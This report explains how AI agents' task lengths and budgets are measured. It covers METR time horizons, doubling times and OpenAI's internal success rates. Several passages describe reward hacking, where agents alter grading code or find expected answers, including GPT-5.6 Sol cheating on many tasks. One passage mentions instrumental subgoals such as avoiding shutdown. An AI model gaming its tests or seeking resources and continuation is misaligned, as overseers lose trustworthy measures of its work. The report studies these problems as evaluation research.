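# How fast AI agents are getting longer tasks and larger compute budgets

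## What a bounded AI service is, and five ways to measure the size of a job

An AI agent is a program that works on a task in many steps, repeatedly running a language model and carrying out the actions that the model's output calls for. Companies first sold language models as services that answered one request at a time, using a small and roughly fixed amount of computation for each answer. Since 2025 they have increasingly sold agents as well, which may work for minutes or hours within spending limits that the customer can raise. AI developers, forecasters and safety researchers all follow this growth, but they do not all measure the same thing. For example, a "five-hour task" might mean one that takes a person five hours or one that takes a machine five hours.

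### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes text and computes a likely continuation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it "a machine for continuing text". The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies bill for its use by the token. Osmani's *Agentic Engineering Glossary* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 600-word page is about 800 tokens. Every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

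Without further software, a model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and although its output can include a request to use a tool, other software has to carry out the request, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. The agent loop does this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text so far and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

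Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass through the loop, the agent runs the tests and three fail. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the code, and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth pass, it reports that it has finished.

The harness is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and keeps the history. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent says, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have: a loop, tools, a way to manage what enters the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. A limit on steps or spending is one such control, because ordinary code enforces it whatever text the model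 produces.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent works and who sets its limits, such as a programmer at a keyboard or a firm that runs hundreds of agents on one account. A budget is the most that the agent may use on a job. The principal can state it in tokens, money, steps or clock time. Anthropic's developer kit can cap both the number of passes through the loop and the dollars spent. A cap of two passes would have ended the test repair before the agent had edited anything. With no cap, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can then run long. The bill can exceed the dollar cap by about the cost of one response, because the harness can count that cost only after the response arrives.

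Companies use the word "turn" inconsistently. Bolin uses it for everything an agent does between a user's message and the return of control to the user, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation uses it for a single trip through the agent's loop. The wider sense is more useful for questions of supervision, so this report uses "turn" in that sense and calls a single trip a "pass".

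### A page to translate and a codebase to keep working

A bounded service does one specified task within a fixed limit of time and computation and then stops. Translating one page from German into English is an example. The page is perhaps 800 tokens long, the translation is about the same length, and the model can produce it in a single call lasting several seconds. Nothing carries over to the next page. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a call like this as the degenerate case of an agent, one that may call the model once and take no outside action.

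A service that runs in a loop can still be bounded if it has a specified end and an enforced limit. The test repair took four passes, but it was due to end when the tests passed, and the principal could have limited it to ten passes or one dollar.

Now suppose the instruction is to keep a codebase, all of a product's source code, in working order. This job has no end, because other people's software that the product depends on will change, users will report faults, and a repair in one place will break something in another. The agent needs notes on what it has already done, which harnesses store in text files or small databases. It also needs standing permission to alter files and a way to start work when a test fails, without anybody asking. Its history will outgrow the context window, and the harness will then replace the older part with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions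 from early in a conversation may be lost in the process, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request. Nobody can say at the outset how many tokens the job will take, so the principal can only set a weekly or monthly allowance and decide, as results come in, whether to raise it.

Budgets matter to AI risk because a system with more time and computation has more room to pursue instrumental subgoals, which are goals that help with many other goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A translation service with a few seconds and a couple of thousand tokens has little room to pursue these subgoals and little reason to, since extra resources would hardly help it finish a page. An agent that maintains a codebase for months has much more room, and wider access or a guarantee of continued operation would plausibly help it do its job.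 The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the case for bounded services in 2019. If some of the safety of these services comes from their small budgets, it weakens as people grant larger ones, so it matters how large the budgets people grant actually are.

### Five measures

*Human task length* is the working time a skilled person would need for the job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates it mostly by timing paid experts on its tasks. The estimate depends on who does the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the experts come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The job must also be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people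 could divide them up.

A time horizon uses this measure to describe a model rather than a job. It is the human task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems and similarly describes a horizon as the human completion time of tasks that an AI solves half the time.

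*Run time* is the clock time an agent spends working. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's set-up, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents write code faster, look up less, and often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. Run time is a poor guide to the amount of work in a job, because a faster model or helper agents working in parallel will shorten it.

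*Tokens* measure how much text the model reads and writes. In a long run, most tokens are read rather than written, because the harness resends the whole history on every pass. If each pass adds *a* tokens to the history, pass number *k* reads about *k* × *a* tokens, and *n* passes read about *a* × *n*²/2 in total, so doubling the number of passes roughly quadruples the reading. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth but notes that prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the text, can keep the computing work close to linear.

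*Money* is what the principal pays. It follows tokens only loosely, because models differ in price and caching makes reread text cheaper. News stories also tend to give spending per person, not per job, and a day's spending may cover one large job or many small ones. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its researchers' median spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

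*Time between human checks* is how long the agent acts before a person looks at its work and can stop or correct it. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the interval is short. If the user switches to automatic approval, the next check may not come until the agent stops. This is the hardest of the five measures to observe from outside, because a person may be watching closely without intervening. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to supervise differently rather than less.

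### One job in all five measures

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer asks an agent to move a program's log-in system to a new software library, which would take a skilled person five hours. The agent makes 250 passes through its loop at just under ten seconds each, so it finishes in 40 minutes, and the engineer checks the work once, at the end. Each pass adds about 1,300 tokens to the history, which grows to about 325,000 tokens. In total, the model reads about 40 million tokens, or 30 million words, nearly all of which it had already read on earlier passes. Caching keeps the bill to tens of dollars.

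| Measure | Illustrative value | A change that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Human task length | 5 hours | The person doing the work already knows the program: perhaps 2 hours |
| Run time | 40 minutes | Another provider serves the same model at twice the speed |
| Tokens read | About 40 million | The harness summarises the history whenever it reaches 80,000 tokens: perhaps 10 million |
| Money | Tens of dollars | The provider cuts its prices |
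| Time between human checks | 40 minutes, with one check at the end | The engineer insists on approving every edit |

Some of these changes affect more than one measure. Summarising the history would reduce the cost as well as the amount the agent reads, and requiring approval for every edit would stretch the job over an afternoon, with the agent idle for most of it. But none of the changes to the agent, its harness or its price list affects the five hours, which depend only on the task and on the person whose time is used as the measure.

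The measures can also diverge in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that some of the agents businesses run on Claude watch an email inbox and alert staff to urgent messages. Such an agent may stay in service for months, and its principal may rarely check on it. But a person would need only about a minute to handle each message, so under METR's rule the work is still a one-minute task even after a hundred thousand messages.

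### Human hours in the headlines

News stories usually report human task length, and headlines often present it as run time. TechRadar's headline refers to "two-to-four-hour research tasks", and only the article below it explains that the hours are estimates of human work. Vesti.ru's *Назван главный риск при поручении длинных задач ИИ-агентам*, a Russian news item of October 2026 about the main risk in giving agents long tasks, opens with the claim that the autonomous working time of AI agents is growing. It supports this with METR's horizons, which measure human task length: about one hour for the best models in February 2025, nearly five that November, over six in February 2026, and at least 16 for an early version of an Anthropic model. It describes the last figure as two eight-hour working days, which a reader could easily take to mean that the agent worked alone for two days.

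METR has denied this reading. In the FAQ beside its chart, it begins its answer to whether the time horizon is the length of time that agents can act autonomously with "No", and explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task. METR (2026), a note by one of the original study's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. These denials are less widely known than the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recalls that MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and the writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, on the many ways people read too much into it.

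If agents are several times faster than people, an agent might finish a 16-hour task in two to four hours. Anyone who reads "16 hours" as run time therefore overestimates how long the agent worked, and probably how long it went without a check. The figure also doesn't include how many tokens the agent used or who agreed to pay for them, which anyone relying on small budgets for safety would need to know.

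In February 2026 Anthropic set the two kinds of figure side by side. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, while the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile turn about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing these figures directly, partly because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and partly because METR tests agents with no person present and nothing real at stake, whereas Claude Code users interrupt the agent and it pauses to ask them questions. Anthropic also argued that users were giving the models less freedom than they could handle. On that account, the gap comes partly from the difference in units and partly from human caution, and only the second part can shrink as people get used to leaving agents alone.

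## How task length is measured and how fast it doubles

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning the task length at which it would succeed half the time. To get this figure, METR ran the model on tasks that people had already been timed doing, recorded which runs succeeded, and fitted a curve to the results. Every step involves choices that can change the estimate, some by a few per cent and others by a factor of two or more. The rate at which horizons double is less sensitive to these choices than any single horizon is, because many of the likely errors shift all the horizons together.

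### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. Its 170 tasks included machine learning research-engineering problems from RE-Bench and a broader range of software problems from HCAST. The researchers added 66 shorter tasks of their own, according to the conference version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Each task stands alone, has a clear goal and comes with a program that scores the result. The shortest takes a person a couple of seconds. One of the longest, according to a review of the paper on emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

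METR times experts in software, machine learning or security, who average about five years of experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to the emptysqua.re review, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. People could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while an ordinary average would be five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took to check the task.

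METR also prepares the model by trying it in several harnesses on a small development set, picking one, and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool call in the wrong format. It then does six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original paper.) The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least a week or two because the testing software breaks and some of the tasks turn out to need repair.

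After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. The horizon is therefore an estimate of what a model can do on a generous token budget, and the model may do less on a smaller one.

METR also looks for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed the scoring program without doing the job properly. An agent might, for example, find the expected answers on the test machine or alter the code that grades it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff flag more by hand, and several human reviewers then decide how to score each one.

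### The curve and its two horizons

Raw results don't give a horizon directly, because success doesn't fall neatly as tasks get longer. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR smooths over this by fitting a logistic curve to the success rate, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis. The curve can take this form:

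p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted success rate, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half for any b.

Rearranging the formula gives the odds of failure, (1 − p)/p, as (t/h)^b. At a success rate of 80% the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Setting (t/h)^b equal to one quarter and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

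h80 = h × 4^(−1/b)

For Opus 4.5 on the first suite, METR put the 50% horizon at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, so 4^(1/b) = 10.7 and b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58. With this b and the 289-minute horizon, the formula predicts success on about 85% of 15-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

This curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length multiplying Opus 4.5's odds of failure by only about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for the models in the original paper. METR counts the slope per doubling of task length, so this corresponds to a b of about 0.87. At that value, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and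 an average slope would have an 80% horizon of nearly an hour, about twice what METR found for Opus 4.5.

METR's curve roughly estimates a model's chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen task of a given length. Some one-hour tasks are much harder for a model than others, and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. A model might therefore do better on a one-hour task of typical difficulty than the curve indicates, and someone who knows a job is routine could reasonably trust an agent with a longer task than the 80% horizon suggests.

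METR doesn't publish horizons for much higher reliability. The formula for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows how badly the curve extrapolates. METR estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If scoring faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

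### Two task suites and a correction

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite. The table gives six of these estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

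| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against their release dates, using only models that were the best available when they came out. The slope gives the number of doublings per year. A doubling time of D months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, so seven months gives about 3.3x and 3.6 months about 10x. Over two years, those rates give about 11x and 100x.

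| Published | Suite and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First suite, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3x |
| January 2026 | First suite, since 2019, with later models added | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6x |
| January 2026 | First suite, since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6x |
| January 2026 | First suite, since 2024 | 109 days | 10x |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019, with first-suite figures for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6x |
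| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| March 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected | Recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20% | – |
| November 2026 | New suite with much longer tasks | About 3.6 months, as reported | 10x |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. With either suite, the doubling time since 2024 is roughly half the doubling time since 2019. This suggests that growth has sped up, but METR published no confidence intervals for the period since 2024, which contains few record-setting models. The whole Time Horizon 1.1 trend is based on 11 such models.

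In 2025, METR tested other shapes for the trend, using data up to March of that year. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing in the data and small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. Most of the models in the table of horizons came out after the period these data cover.

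The March 2026 correction fixed a mistake in regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's account, the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The doubling time should have changed by much less than 20%. At 89 days per doubling, horizons doubled nearly eight times between early 2024 and the newest model. If the newest model lost the full 20% and a model from early 2024 lost nothing, the cut would remove about a third of one doubling and raise the doubling time to about 93 days.

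### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update replaces a task suite that had become too easy. METR (2026) had said in its February progress report that it needed longer tasks because most of those used to measure the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some call for judgment that a program can't easily score.

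*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval for either number and doesn't say which years the doubling time covers. At about 110 days, it is longer than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 and shorter than METR's estimate for the period since 2023, though within the confidence interval for the latter.

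Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1 when it came out in November 2025. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5 times in a little over nine months, doubling about every three months. This rough estimate is close to the reported trend, but the two horizons come from different task suites, and "about a working week" could easily mean 30 or 50 hours.

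Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. METR would struggle to avoid this, because timing several experts on week-long tasks is expensive and many of them would give up. It still weakens the result, since METR measures a model's ability in human time. Long horizons are also harder to interpret, as METR warned in January. All its tasks at that point were self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration, so it isn't clear what a horizon of months would imply about such jobs.

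### Which errors change the doubling time

If METR's human times were all half as long as they should be, correcting them would double every model's horizon, from GPT-4's to Opus 4.5's. The trend line on a logarithmic chart would move up but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change.

An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. Suppose estimators tend to guess too low for long tasks, so that their estimates rise only as the 0.9 power of the true time. The logarithm of every horizon would then grow at 90% of its true rate, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 3.2 months. If estimators guessed too high for long tasks, the true doubling time would be longer than the measured one. METR becomes more exposed to this kind of error as it moves to longer tasks and relies more on estimates.

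METR's analysis treats the average human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran it to allow for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks where nobody succeeded and METR had to use an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Allowing for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

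Failed attempts matter because METR counts only the people who finished. If a task takes most experts 12 hours and the limit is eight, only the fastest would finish, and METR would record the task as shorter than it is. A model that solved it would then get too little credit.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might bias the trend. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's line shows.

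METR (2026) found that random noise in the human times may make the newest models' 50% horizons look too long. Noise flattens the fitted curve. If METR records a two-hour task as taking eight hours, a good model will often succeed on it and so seem to do well on eight-hour tasks. The opposite error makes the same model seem to fail at short tasks. The flattening lowers the 80% horizon and, for models that can do nearly everything in the suite, raises the 50% horizon. METR's researcher estimated that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with anything from no change to 60% possible, and perhaps raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

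Applying both central corrections to Opus 4.5's first-suite figures gives a 50% horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. This would raise b from 0.58 to about 0.76, closer to the average for earlier models, so noise may explain much of why Opus 4.5's curve is unusually flat. The correction for noise would lower the 50% horizon and ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts would raise it, but nobody has shown which effect is larger on the longest tasks.

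### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the first suite. The times for the rest are estimates. These long tasks matter most for measuring the best models.

The wide intervals show that the long tasks constrain the estimates only loosely. For Opus 4.5, the interval on the first suite ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. On Time Horizon 1.1 it narrowed to between about three and 12 hours, which still spans two doublings. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means that it repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and runs and repeats the fit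 on each sample. This method accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but it can't detect an error that all the tasks share.

*How to game the METR plot* illustrates the problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. The critique notes that the curve then fell below the range of plausible success rates for the one-to-two-hour tasks. With so few tasks at each length, a couple of unusual ones can change the horizon substantially, and a company could raise it deliberately by training its model on similar tasks.

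The estimated doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR switched suites, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time lies inside the interval for the old one, but that interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so it is wider than the change we should expect between two suites that overlap this much.

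METR also changed the system that runs its evaluations, but it concluded that most of the change in horizons between suites came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. On the first suite, switching from the old system to the new one changed Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, and o3's from 94 to 78. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old system, perhaps because its prompts suited them.

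### Models that outgrow the suite

A model's horizon can be estimated precisely only if the model fails enough tasks. If it solves nearly everything in the suite, the data show that the horizon is long but not how long. The logistic curve still produces a number, but it is unstable. For example, a model with b equal to 0.58 that succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. If it succeeds on 70% of them with the same slope, the horizon becomes about 34 hours, and at 85% it is over 150 hours. With only 31 long tasks, different results on a handful of them can turn a one-day horizon into a horizon of weeks.

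When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. At the time, it had published no horizon for some other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR cautions that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. So a gap on the chart is not evidence that progress has stopped.

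### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

When a model cheats on many tasks, its horizon depends on how METR scores those runs. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring method. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 24, or between four and five doublings, which is more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

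Each way of scoring a cheating run has drawbacks. Counting it as a failure is the strictest choice and fits a customer's view, because a program that passes its tests by altering them is useless. But it can understate the model's ability, since the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting the run as a success overstates ability, because it credits the model with hours of human work that it didn't do. Leaving the run out assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the ones where it didn't cheat. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, the remaining runs will make the model look better than it is.

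Cheating distorts the measured time horizon most for strong models. On short tasks, a capable agent usually succeeds without cheating, so a few disputed runs barely move the curve. On long tasks, honest success is rarer and there are fewer runs, so disputed runs make up more of the evidence that determines a strong model's horizon. METR can repair tasks that are easy to cheat on, as it did for Time Horizon 1.1, but each new model may find a weakness that earlier ones missed.

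Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to give an agent an eight-hour job needs to know how often it will do the job as asked, so cheating should count as failure. A safety researcher estimating the most a model could accomplish would also look at the higher figures, though METR's suite can't support a number like 270 hours.

### Other measurements of the trend

*BRIDGE* (2026) tests the trend with a different statistical method, item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. The paper applies it to the results of many models on several benchmarks. The inferred difficulty of each task rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people needed for it, and the paper uses this relationship to estimate human times for new benchmarks without timing anybody. It finds that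 the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, or 4x per year.

This supports both METR's use of human time as a measure of difficulty and exponential growth. But the evidence is only partly independent, because the researchers needed human completion times to convert difficulty into hours. Their rate is slower than METR's for recent years and closer to METR's for the whole period since 2019.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons only on cybersecurity tasks. In December 2025 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8x per year. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, which is about 7x per year.

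The two series measure different things, so one can double every eight months and the other every four. METR's suite includes some security tasks, but most of its tasks are in software and machine learning. When METR extended its method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

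## Whether the measured task lengths hold in real work

Few jobs come with a clear goal and a scoring program, as METR's tasks do. Lee points out that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, goals may change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. AI companies are in the best position to check how much this matters, because they can see what their own staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI and Google have both published such figures, and the tasks in them are much shorter than METR's chart would suggest at the same success rate.

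### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

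Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's success rates for specific tasks with rates that TechRadar gives for three broad categories from August to October, which probably include some of the specific tasks. Two of the specific-task rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Work | Level | Unaided success |
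|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | Specific task | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | Specific task | 25% |

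At OpenAI, agents did worst on engineering inside the company's own systems, although METR's suite, which consists mostly of software and machine learning tasks, might suggest they would do best on engineering. Knowledge of the surrounding code probably matters most in this work. Inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users, has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large system that other people wrote. An agent that monitors a training run, the long computation that produces a model, mostly watches for signs of trouble and reports them.

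An agent that succeeds only 35% of the time can still be worth using. If a task would take a researcher five hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, the agent saves an average of 1.75 hours before checking and 1.25 hours after it. That gain depends on checking being quick, and OpenAI's researchers told the company that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. They still value the tools highly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer helped by a 2024 model.

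### How OpenAI decides that an agent succeeded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first report in the series, describes how an "agentic classifier", a model that can look things up as it works, examines each session and judges whether the agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI can't time several experts on each request, as METR does for many of its tasks, so it uses an estimate of how long a human would take as a proxy for difficulty. It counts only tasks for which it can find a true outcome, leaves out cases where the classifier was uncertain, and omits any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

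The choice of tasks and the estimates of their length could both bias the success rates. Tasks whose outcomes can be found are probably easier than the rest, because someone can tell whether they worked, so dropping the others would make agents look better. Errors in the time estimates would put tasks in the wrong length group.

In September OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes therefore leaves out many jobs that an agent and a researcher finished together. This helps reconcile the November rates with OpenAI's September claim that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that fails at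 most six-hour jobs when left alone might still complete a three-day job if someone corrects it along the way.

OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and their success rates stayed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of requests, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

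The mix of work may have shifted in this way. OpenAI reported in September that research and infrastructure code dominated agents' work in January, and that technical help and monitoring had since grown notably. Agents do best at those last two. But in the two-task example, monitoring's share would have to grow by about 43 percentage points to produce the whole 23-point rise in the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, which seems too much for seven months. Researchers also began to delegate more high-level work, which probably lowered the success rate. The agents almost certainly improved, but the published rates don't show by how much.

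### Google's figure and Naam's objection

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about nine minutes. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even though some components are becoming automated.

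In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about what agents can do. He estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, which is higher than OpenAI's own data would give because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools.

METR has not measured the newest models, so for comparison he estimates their benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. He uses a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. These estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

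### How much of the gap is real

METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for such an expert, a five-hour job by METR's measure might count as half an hour. OpenAI says only that its estimate is the time a human would take, so the right correction could be anywhere from none to a factor of ten.

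The benchmark figure is also uncertain because Naam extrapolated it beyond the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, which was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The table shows how much each correction would shrink the gap.

| Comparison at 80% success | OpenAI (16 minutes) | Google (9 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's extrapolated benchmark horizon | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
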